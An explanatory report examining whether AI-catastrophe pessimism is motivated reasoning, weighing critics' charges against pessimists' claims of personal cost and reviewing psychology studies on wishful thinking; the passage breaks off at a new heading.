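# The costly-belief reply to the charge that AI pessimism is motivated

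## What is the argument, and what accusation does it answer?

The costly-belief reply is an argument that people worried about artificial intelligence use to defend their motives. Critics charge that those who expect AI to end in catastrophe believe it because the belief suits them, whether by winning them attention, making them feel important or helping them raise money. The accused answer that the belief has brought them dread, ridicule and lost income, and that nobody would adopt it for comfort. Versions of the exchange go back at least to 2023. It intensified in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

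### The terms

AI pessimism is the belief that advanced AI will probably, or with substantial probability, cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. People who hold it differ widely on how likely the catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, puts the chance that AI will take over at 10% to 20% and calls the figure a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The milder form of the belief is common among researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had published at AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction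 or a similarly permanent loss of human power. An academic who ticks "10%" on a questionnaire gives up very little. The accusation and the reply are both about a much smaller group, who have made the belief public and built part of their lives around it.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that a person steers, usually without realising it, towards what it would be rewarding to believe. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) take their definition from a 1990 paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, that people are more likely to arrive at conclusions that they want to arrive at. Psychologists distinguish an accuracy goal, which is to get the answer right, from a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. The same person can hold both strongly. In the usual narrow sense, reasoning is motivated when the directional goal prevails and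 biases how the person handles evidence.

In wishful thinking, the best-known kind of motivated reasoning, people judge an outcome more likely because they want it to happen. But people can want to reach a conclusion for other reasons. Hutmacher and colleagues list staying consistent with one's earlier beliefs, keeping a good self-image, fending off a threat to one's identity, gaining money and saving effort. In their example, a coffee drinker may resist a study linking coffee to ill health because they enjoy coffee, or because being a coffee drinker has become part of who they are. Similarly, an analyst who has predicted a war for ten years may badly want to conclude that it is coming without wanting to live through it. This would be motivated reasoning without wishful thinking, and that possibility is the main difficulty for the costly-belief reply.

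The argument over AI pessimism is about incentives partly because there is no agreed unbiased estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe against which to measure Hinton's or Soares's. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that calling a judgement biased requires some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. Without that, the accusers list what pessimists gain from their belief, and the pessimists reply by listing what they lose.

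### The accusation

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a careful and fairly full version of the charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He wanted to explain why even people who know AI well warn of human extinction, on grounds that he thinks come more from science fiction than from science.

Ng begins with direct incentives. Companies that train large models gain if governments put heavy rules on their competitors, including those that give their models away. Entrepreneurs can use the danger to interest investors, since a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!" Fear is an easy way to get attention. It also lets companies "play savior" by promising that their products will be the safe ones, and legislators by promising that their bill will protect the public. Anyone who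 sells help with compliance benefits from more laws, and here Ng alludes to a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California AI safety law.

Ng then describes a more gradual process. He says he has watched people begin with mild statements about the dangers of AI, get some attention or praise for them, and "double down", growing more alarmist over time. After a few such steps, they also feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, which he calls commitment and consistency bias. A person could go through this process without lying and end up sincerely terrified, so the belief it produces does not have to be pleasant. The mechanism is plausible, but Ng gives no names or numbers, only his own word that he has seen it happen.

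He also limits the charge. He writes that the motives behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess", so he usually argues about a policy's effects rather than his opponents' psychology. He also acknowledges his own strong leanings in favour of the AI community and open source. Read with those remarks, the letter in The Batch describes pressures on a population of speakers and doesn't justify conclusions about the motives of Yoshua Bengio or any other individual.

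Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French institute Inria, was less restrained when he discussed Coxon's resignation in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the newspaper *Libération*. He said that young people who resign from AI companies "know they're going to attract attention", and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and look very important. He called the result a "grand moralizing performance". He also denied that they sacrifice anything real, because the people who claim to be giving up money already have their stock options. But he thought Bengio "a little different", since Bengio does practical work on safety, and he mostly disputed Hinton's arguments rather than his motives, saying that no step in Hinton's case for superintelligence is credible.

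The charge also has a historical form. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reviews nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which many people expected to end civilisation, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". If so, AI is only the latest thing to meet a long-standing demand for doom. The record deserves some weight, though less than it may seem to. Nobody would be left to record a successful forecast of extinction, so the record of such forecasts can contain only failures. This does not apply to forecasts of mass starvation or resource wars, which would have left plenty of witnesses. The article also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which one should evaluate separately from the trend.

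### The reply

Bengio, a Turing Award winner, opens his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying that he is sorting through the arguments partly for his own sake, "because I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He expresses the same wish in his answers to an imagined sceptic. When the sceptic suggests that a superhuman AI would understand human values and so pose no problem, Bengio replies, "I wish you were right". When the sceptic asks whether the discussion is hype that serves a clique of experts and a few companies, he says that superhuman AI may still be decades away and that he hopes it is. He adds elsewhere that he used to share the sceptic's view of the timing, but cut his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

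Bengio never argues that these wishes show he is reliable. A reader infers that they can hardly have led him to his conclusion, since he wishes the opposite were true.

Two other pessimists, Soares and Yudkowsky, come closer to making the argument outright in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, because there they are answering a question about their motives. They disclose that MIRI pays their salaries from donations by people who think the issue is important, and that their book might bring in more donations. They don't expect to make money from the book in the average case, because the advance was spent on publicity and royalties go first to repay MIRI. They "would love to be wrong" and would be "ecstatic" to find that civilisation is not in danger, since they could then retire or earn more elsewhere. They add that they have changed their minds before. MIRI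 began as the Singularity Institute, a project to build superintelligence, and Yudkowsky took a year to see that this would not automatically go well.

In extracts from the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, posted in a forum thread by foyle, Yudkowsky also says that he and his colleagues have tried to arrange matters so that he could admit to having been completely wrong and still support himself. This is a sensible precaution against one of the pressures Ng describes, since a person whose income depends on a belief has a strong financial reason to keep it. It does less to relieve the pressure to protect his reputation. A person may also hope that the danger is unreal without hoping to discover that he has reasoned badly about it for years.

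Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Motivated reasoning leads people to beliefs that serve them.
2. AI pessimism harms the people who hold it.
3. So AI pessimism is probably not the product of motivated reasoning.

The conclusion needs the word "probably" because the first premise states only a tendency. The larger difficulty is the meaning of "serve". The first premise is false if a belief can serve someone only by being comfortable, because people also reason their way towards consistency, money and a good opinion of themselves. Counting those benefits makes the first premise more plausible but the second much harder to establish. Showing that AI pessimism has costs is then not enough, because the costs must exceed all the belief's benefits, compared with the other beliefs the person might have held. This report calls that difference the net cost.

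The second premise also has to concern the harm of *believing* that AI is dangerous. If AI is about to kill everyone, that is bad for optimists and pessimists alike, and it gives neither a reason to avoid the thought. When Soares and Yudkowsky say they would be ecstatic to learn that there is no danger, they are expressing a preference about the world. For the argument to work, the belief itself must make their lives worse, whether or not it is true.

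Pessimists and their defenders mention three sorts of harm, and each supports a different version of the reply.

The anxiety version rests on how the belief feels. Hinton told the BBC in January 2026 that he was "very sad" about what AI had become, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). In an article that LeadingAge Ohio reposted, a reporter asked Yudkowsky and Soares whether they personally expected superintelligence to kill them, and they answered "yeah" and "yup". Few people would choose to believe that for comfort. This version is strongest against the charge of wishful thinking, and it applies even to a pessimist who never voices the belief in public.

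The social version rests on what other people think of the pessimist. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that humans have long disliked sounding alarmist, and that his own bluntness might put some people off. Pessimists can also be mocked by eminent people. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei "deluded" in October 2026. This version depends on whose opinion the pessimist cares about, since someone who loses standing with strangers may regain it among fellow believers.

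The material version rests on money and careers, and Coxon is its clearest recent case. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so Jordan's complaint about stock options partly applies to him. It may apply more to earlier resigners. Mills notes that others who left AI companies over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Hinton made a different kind of sacrifice when he left Google in 2023 and, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) relates, began campaigning to warn people about his own life's work.

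If people believed what comforted them about AI, it would be more natural to suspect optimists of motivated reasoning than pessimists, and some pessimists make this argument. The campaign group PauseAI argues that people keep asking for opinions about AI because they want to hear that everything is fine. It compares them to workers in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, who took six minutes on average to start leaving. Around a thousand of them stopped to shut down computers and finish other office tasks. This example shows that people can be slow to act on a danger, but it is weaker evidence about what they believe after thinking about one for years.

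### Sincerity and accuracy

People on both sides often confuse the accusation "you do not really believe this" with the accusation "you believe this for bad reasons."

The first charge is insincerity. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes how, after Coxon's resignation, many Twitter users accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, or "psyop". Johnston blames much of this on industry insiders with ulterior motives, while granting that well-funded groups do promote the message about AI risk. Alexander lists similar claims about the companies, such as that they talk up the danger to advertise the product, to distract from present harms, or to get rivals regulated out of business. He answers that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These are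 good points about sincerity, but people can sincerely hold a view for a long time and still have reached it through motivated reasoning.

LeCun makes the second accusation with the word "deluded", since deluded people believe what they say. Ng makes both accusations in his letter in The Batch. An entrepreneur who raises money by pointing to a product's danger may not believe in the danger, whereas a person whose statements grow with each round of praise may come to believe them. Jordan also combines the two, telling Cerf that naivety among the young people who resigned comes with a certain cynicism.

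A sacrifice bears fairly directly on the charge of insincerity. Someone who issues warnings he doesn't believe, for gain, should stop when he loses more than he gains from them. If Coxon had been trying to profit by inflating the value of Anthropic shares, he would have waited the two months until he owned some. But a sacrifice counts only against the motives it outweighs. Jordan accused Coxon of wanting attention, and the lost equity is not evidence against that motive. According to Mills, Coxon's resignation post drew more than 115 million views.

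The charge of bad reasons is harder to answer this way. Suppose that Ng's sequence of praise and consistency produced someone's pessimism. That person would now be a sincere believer, and would lie awake, put up with ridicule and turn down money just as readily as someone persuaded by the evidence. The sacrifices can therefore count against this charge only if the first premise holds, that is, if a motive strong enough to bend the person's reasoning would have bent it towards a belief that demanded less sacrifice. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, joshdmay says that people who profit from bold forecasts about AI are not necessarily lying and have more likely "drunk their own Kool-Aid". He thinks the same happens to critics of AI whose livelihoods the technology threatens.

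Neither accusation, even if proved, would show that AI pessimism is false. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but concedes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that if the most biased person in the world says it is raining, that does not make it sunny. Equally, an honest person who has given up a great deal for a belief may be mistaken.

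Ng and the two MIRI authors agree that arguments about AI should carry more weight than arguments about the people making them. Outsiders who can follow the technical case can judge those arguments themselves. Otherwise, they have to decide whom to trust, and it then matters what the pessimists have actually given up and what they have gained in return.

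## What do AI pessimists pay for their belief, and what do they get from it?

Believing that AI will probably cause a catastrophe brings dread. Telling other people invites ridicule, and acting on the belief can mean losing a job or putting off having children. Many pessimists experience only the dread, and few have done anything like what Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

### The cost of believing

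Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, had thought about AI safety for about seven years before it frightened him. After seeing GPT-4, he pictured in detail how things could go wrong in his own life. He then cried every few days for perhaps two months, which he compares to the grief of someone who has learned that they have a fatal disease. He describes this in a conversation with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. They published it not long after Britain's AI summit of November 2023. Ivanov's own fear began in 2022, when he read a conversation between a Google engineer and LaMDA, a chatbot that the engineer believed to be conscious. Ivanov became extremely anxious and had panic attacks.

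Most of Ivanov's clients from the field are anxious about the danger too. Some fear that AI will kill their children, and others that they will die young or suffer for eternity. Some are too anxious to work, which makes them more anxious because they think the work is vital. Ivanov calls his sample small and biased. Some bias is almost unavoidable, since people who feel fine seldom see a therapist.

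Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking, has somewhat broader evidence. He told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that his team had surveyed people working on threats to humanity's survival, factory farming and other neglected problems. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. The median respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list. Of those who answered, 54% reported anxiety or worry about the work, 59% reported burnout, 68% had trouble switching off, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

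These figures suggest that the work is hard on people, but the costly-belief reply needs evidence that the belief itself is. Young academics also experience burnout and guilt, and they work long hours in insecure jobs but mostly do not expect the world to end. Only 22% of Greenberg's respondents reported a fear of death. He had no comparison group, and he combined AI safety workers with people who worry about farm animals. People with problems may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about problems, which would inflate the figures, but anyone who found the dread unbearable had probably already left, which would lower them.

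Evidence about the general public is weaker. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia and classed 96% of them as anxious about death in connection with AI. They used a standard questionnaire about existential anxiety and added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before every item. Nobody answered it without those words, so the survey cannot separate fear of AI from ordinary fear of death. Nearly half the participants did not know about recent AI such as ChatGPT, and 82% answered "no" to "I know life has meaning", which raises doubts about how they understood the questions. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that more people are taking their worries about AI to therapists, though those worries need not be about extinction.

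Even when a pessimist suffers real dread, the belief may not be its source. Ivanov suspects both that expecting to die soon makes people depressed and that depressed people more readily believe everyone will die soon. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the psychiatric literature, supports the second claim, listing a tendency to read uncertain events as catastrophes and a low tolerance of uncertainty among the things that may reinforce such fears. Ivanov calls himself somewhat anxious. If someone like him would otherwise have lain awake over nuclear war, AI pessimism has changed what he dreads without adding much to his dread.

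Meindertsma also thinks that the field selects for people who do not feel the danger. To reach the conclusion that AI could kill everyone, a person usually has to spend a long time thinking about frightening hypotheticals. Many people stop early, and Meindertsma says they often tell him they don't want to go too far into something that sounds so bad. Those who carry on tend to be good at keeping an idea apart from their feelings and daily life, which also lets them hold the conclusion calmly.

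Meindertsma's impression from inside the movement is that the people who become convinced of extinction are disproportionately those who can think about it without terror. If he is right, the anxiety version of the reply overstates how much distress the belief causes, because outsiders who imagine being convinced expect to be terrified. Meindertsma himself thought about the danger for years with almost no distress. Dread that arrives years after a belief cannot have prevented anyone from forming it. It can still be a reason to drop the belief. Meindertsma kept his, although he says he sometimes has to hide from the truth to function. Greenberg's survey found few clinical disorders, which is consistent with his impression of who becomes convinced but does not test it.

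### The cost of saying so

Meindertsma says that more people than ever have thought him a lunatic since he took up AI safety, and that he feels he is risking his public image. In 2023, Ivanov believed that superhuman AI might arrive, and everyone might die, within about two years. He expected people outside the field to think him crazy if he said so, which gave him a strong incentive to say ten years instead. Anyone who said two years also risked being wrong in public, and the two years have now passed.

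Meindertsma says that organisations working on AI policy censor themselves too, asking politicians for less than they think necessary and sounding far more worried in private. This is good evidence that ridicule is a real drawback of the belief, since people go to some trouble to avoid it. But those who soften their message avoid at least some of it. A pessimist who tells a minister that AI "raises serious questions" and tells friends that everyone will die has not faced the full social consequences of the belief.

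That social penalty has probably fallen since 2023, though not in every group. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (YouGov) reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. A liberal who admits to the worry now agrees with most other liberals, while a conservative who admits to it agrees with about the same share of conservatives as in 2023.

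The wording of a poll also affects the results. In a poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov found 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked instead about "a technology" and found 41% concerned, even though AI is a technology. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, so someone who raises the concern with colleagues there may still be in the minority.

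Sharing a worry is also different from organising one's life around it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. These people would presumably not laugh at someone who said that AI might kill everyone, but they might still find it odd if that person quit a job over it.

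Inside the industry, at least one senior pessimist can now speak plainly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In few industries would a senior manager publicly endorse such a charge against his own employer. Eminent critics such as LeCun still ridicule pessimists as deluded. But someone who first spoke up in 2014 could expect fewer allies than someone who does so today, so the social version of the reply is stronger for the earlier speaker.

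### The cost of acting on it

Coxon gave up his equity because he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later, not because Anthropic had already done something to offend him. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The sacrifice was large by ordinary standards but perhaps smaller by his, since a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic can expect to find well-paid work again.

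When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, expecting to lose vested shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said that it would not take back anyone's vested equity, so Kokotajlo seems to have lost much less than he was prepared to. The loss he expected is still the one that matters in judging his motives, because he had to weigh it when he refused. A tally of pessimists' losses, though, should include only what they actually lost.

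David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. He gave up a senior job. But people can leave a company because they dislike how it behaves, whatever they think about human extinction, so his departure alone is weak evidence of what AI pessimists give up for their belief.

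On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. If the researchers are right, people can lose their jobs for pressing safety concerns inside an AI company, but on OpenAI's account these three lost theirs for breaking rules about information, which had little to do with pessimism. Either way, they did not choose their loss as Coxon chose his, so it shows less about what they would willingly give up.

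Most pessimists have no shares in an AI company to give up. Their decisions concern ordinary savings, careers and families, and the evidence about these decisions is mostly anecdotal. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes Alex, an engineer at a startup that fights ageing. Alex expects AI either to destroy humanity or to bring a utopia that stops ageing anyway, so he decides that his job is meaningless and quits. He also wonders whether there is any point in investing, exercising or flossing his teeth. If the catastrophe does not come, he will be poorer and possibly in worse health.

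Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says that some people in these fields are deciding whether to delay having children or not have them at all, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. This is a big sacrifice, but it comes from wanting to work on the problem as well as from believing in it, since someone who held the same belief and did nothing about it could have children on the usual schedule.

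A person can also give up a career to work on AI safety and then fail to build one in that field. Ivanov found his move into the field rough because so many clever people were competing for places.

### What pessimists get

Ivanov nevertheless says he chose to work on AI safety partly because it is "a lot of fun". He enjoys the competition, the constant need to improve and working out how to have more influence. His other reasons include fear of the danger, a wish for some control over it, career opportunities and the company of very smart people. He adds that part of his motivation is tribalism. He likes belonging to a group of good people working on what may be the world's most important problem, and says "My ego likes this." He also suspects he has motives he is unaware of.

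Few people say this so frankly, and Ivanov is a committed pessimist with nothing to gain by discrediting his own side. His account is also awkward for the simplest form of the costly-belief reply, because he also had the panic attacks. During a few months when he was too ill to work, he thought less about AI. He realised that he could choose to put it out of his mind and live an acceptable life with an occasional spark of anxiety, but he went back to it.

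Meindertsma gets much less pleasure from it, and finds his ordinary job, writing databases and software, far more fun than anything he does about AI. He does the AI work because he feels responsible, and when he writes to politicians he feels that a mistake could put lives at risk. So even influence can feel like a burden to the person who has it. He does mention one possible hidden motive: he expects AI to make his software company useless, which may have left him less inclined to work on the company.

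Rodriguez felt a "high" when she first became convinced that threats to human survival were real. She thought she had learned something important and true that few people took seriously, and she found the ideas as interesting as a good science fiction novel. Therapists who treat people in the field told her this is common. Greenberg agrees that secret knowledge about the fate of the world is "an incredibly attractive idea", and adds that it can give life meaning and connect people to a community. Rodriguez also admits that she works hard partly because she wants others to admire her for it. If most liberals now worry about extinction, the worry is easier to express, but it no longer makes people feel that they are among the few who know.

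A small number of people also earn a good living. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) puts Yudkowsky's pay for 2024 at $599,970 and Soares's at $236,614, with about $12,000 and $11,000 respectively in other compensation. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects figures from earlier filings, shows that the high pay is recent. Yudkowsky received $103,120 in 2014, $188,233 in 2022 and $573,477 in 2023. Soares, a former Google engineer, received $70,000 in 2016. MIRI paid at least eleven people more than $150,000 in 2024.

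MIRI's accounts do not fit well with the idea that donors rewarded it for louder warnings. Donations fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to about $600,000 in 2024, when MIRI spent $6.5 million, mostly using money from earlier years. The accounts end before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, so they cannot show whether the book brought in donations. They do show that a few pessimists have done well financially, and that most of the improvement came long after they had formed their views.

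### Net cost

For a given person and a given alternative belief, the net cost of AI pessimism is:

net cost = (costs of pessimism − benefits of pessimism) − (costs of the alternative − benefits of the alternative)

A positive result means that pessimism leaves the person worse off than the alternative would. Dread and friendship have no market price, but one can ask how much a person would pay each year to be rid of the dread or to keep the friendship.

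Two invented people, Priya and Tom, illustrate how the effects of pessimism compare with those of believing that the danger is too small to worry about. Priya is a programmer who drops to a four-day week to volunteer for a campaign. Tom, who has a policy degree, leaves a $55,000 job for one at an AI safety nonprofit that pays $95,000. They feel the same dread and embarrass themselves equally in front of their relatives.

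| Yearly effect of pessimism | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Ridicule | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Pay | −$24,000 | +$40,000 |
| Sense of purpose | +$8,000 | +$8,000 |
| New friends | $0 | +$12,000 |
| Net cost | $38,000 − $8,000 = $30,000 | $14,000 − $60,000 = −$46,000 |

The belief costs Priya $30,000 a year and leaves Tom $46,000 better off. Yet Tom could truthfully say that it frightens him and that people mock him for it, so a list of the belief's downsides would not distinguish him from Priya.

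The answer for Tom changes if he has a better alternative. Suppose an AI company would pay him $200,000, which is $145,000 more than his old job paid, if he thought the danger real but manageable. Suppose that belief also gave him the same $8,000 worth of purpose, less $3,000 for a milder dread. He would be $150,000 better off than if he ignored the danger, and $104,000 better off than as a full pessimist. Pessimism now has a net cost for him, although nothing about his life as a pessimist has changed.

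People who argue about MIRI's salaries often compare them with different alternatives without noticing. A critic compares Yudkowsky's $599,970 with what MIRI could pay him if he announced that AI was safe and donors lost interest. A defender compares it with what he might earn at an AI company, where researchers can receive shares as well as a large salary. But an AI company may hire him even if he doesn't change his mind. Hubinger, who received $149,922 from MIRI in 2022 according to ProPublica, now holds a senior post at Anthropic and publicly agrees with Coxon. The gap between nonprofit and company pay is therefore often what someone gives up by refusing to work for a company, which only some pessimists do.

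The timing of the rewards also matters, because a benefit can bias someone's reasoning only if they expect it, consciously or not, while they are reasoning. If Tom became a pessimist before he had heard of any nonprofit that might hire him, his later salary cannot explain how he came to the belief, but it can give him a reason to keep it. Similarly, Yudkowsky's pay in 2024 cannot explain why he began to worry about AI in the early 2000s, though it could make it harder for him to stop. He has said that a donor separately gave him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind.

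## Does fear of an outcome push people to believe it will not happen?

The anxiety version of the costly-belief reply assumes that people who fear a disaster tend to underestimate its likelihood. If so, someone who concludes that AI will kill everyone has done so despite a bias toward the opposite conclusion. Psychologists and economists have looked for this bias in studies involving electric shocks, card games and a fatal inherited disease, and have found it in some settings but not in others.

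### Shocks and losses

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that fear of an outcome pushes people to believe it will not happen. It reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore a device on one wrist that could give them a mild shock. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt could lead to a shock. After a patch with that tilt, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds. The other tilt never led to one. Each participant had helped set the strength of the shock, at a level they rated 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale.

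Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and accuracy could win them a prize, so the sensible course was to report what they had seen. A frightened person might still take comfort in deciding that the patch had tilted the safe way. Engelmann and colleagues therefore used this measure:

wishful thinking = accuracy on safe patterns − accuracy on dangerous patterns

Participants identified 72.3% of safe patches correctly but only 68.6% of dangerous ones. A habit of answering "left" could not have produced this gap, because the dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right. The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. In the second, an animated bag of money exploded whenever a participant lost some.

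| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 50p | about 14 |
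| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of 50p | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third.

Two other explanations fit the results badly. If fear had simply made people careless, their overall accuracy should have dropped under threat, but it barely did. People might also have thought that their answers controlled the losses, but 81% of those asked knew that this was false, and they showed nearly as much wishful thinking as the rest.

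### When the effect grows and shrinks

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade comfort against accuracy. Someone who has glimpsed a pattern has an honest estimate of what it was, and shifts that estimate towards safety in order to feel less anxious. The shift makes a prize less likely, and denying what one has seen also takes mental effort. The best compromise between these produces a wishful-thinking gap, W, of:

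W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much dread matters to the person, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and Z is how bad the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the effort of denying the evidence, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. The numerator has a 2 because the same shift makes people less accurate on dangerous patterns and more accurate on safe ones. If the model is right, wishful thinking should increase as the shock gets worse, and decrease as the prize grows or the evidence gets clearer.

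Clarity had the expected effect in all four experiments. In the experiment that used shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for hard ones.

The prize mattered much less. Raising it from 10p to £8 in the second experiment left the gap at about 17 points. Participants offered the bigger prize took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but the extra effort did little to help them see a brief flash. In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. There, a bigger prize reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking at either prize. The bigger prize seems to have helped only by getting people to collect better evidence.

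The size of the loss also made little difference. Raising it from 10p to £5 increased average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. Nothing in these results suggests that the temptation to deny an outcome keeps growing with the harm, as a pessimist might argue it must for extinction, the worst outcome imaginable. Losing £5 is a poor stand-in for extinction, however. Engelmann and colleagues proposed a different model, in which people can deceive themselves without difficulty up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it.

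The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50p each time a loss pattern appeared, while the other gained 50p each time a gain pattern appeared. Both could expect to finish with £8. The loss group showed the usual wishful thinking, but the gain group leaned slightly towards thinking they had missed out. They may have been hedging, since someone who answers "no gain" still collects the accuracy bonus if no gain comes. Engelmann and colleagues think anxiety explains much of the difference between the groups. This is plausible, but the loss group was only a little more anxious, at 3.32 against 2.88. If the result carries over to AI, fear of catastrophe should distort people's views more than hope of a cure for ageing does.

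### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder that usually appears between ages 30 and 50 and has no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether they have. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) followed 1,001 at-risk people who had not been tested when they joined. Over about ten years, only 7% took the test, although the laboratory fee was $200 to $300.

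At each visit, an examiner looked for signs of the disease, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Oster and colleagues report that untested people whose signs left the examiner at least 99% sure they had the disease put their chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene. Untested people overall also made decisions about retirement and money much as if they knew they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not.

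This looks like wishful thinking about something far worse than a shock, though the evidence is weaker than it first seemed. In 2016, Oster and colleagues published a correction because they had miscalculated the actual risk at each level of symptoms. People with few symptoms had in fact judged their risk correctly. Only those with more advanced symptoms were too optimistic, and by less than the original paper suggested.

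The correction strengthens an objection that Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) had already made in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Huntington's damages parts of the brain that people need in order to notice their own impairments. In studies they review, patients overrated their own abilities but rated other people's accurately. Participants with advanced symptoms may therefore have been unable to recognise them, whatever they wanted to believe. Participants with few symptoms are a better comparison for AI pessimists, and they did not underestimate their chance of a terrible disease, which they put at about 40%.

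The low rate of testing may partly reflect that some people saw little use in a test for an incurable disease, but others probably preferred not to know. People can prefer not to know without believing they are well, and some people at risk believed they had the disease. In interviews for *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, nine people described worrying that ordinary lapses, such as dropping their keys, were symptoms, and one had been "almost certain that I had it".

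### Wanting and predicting

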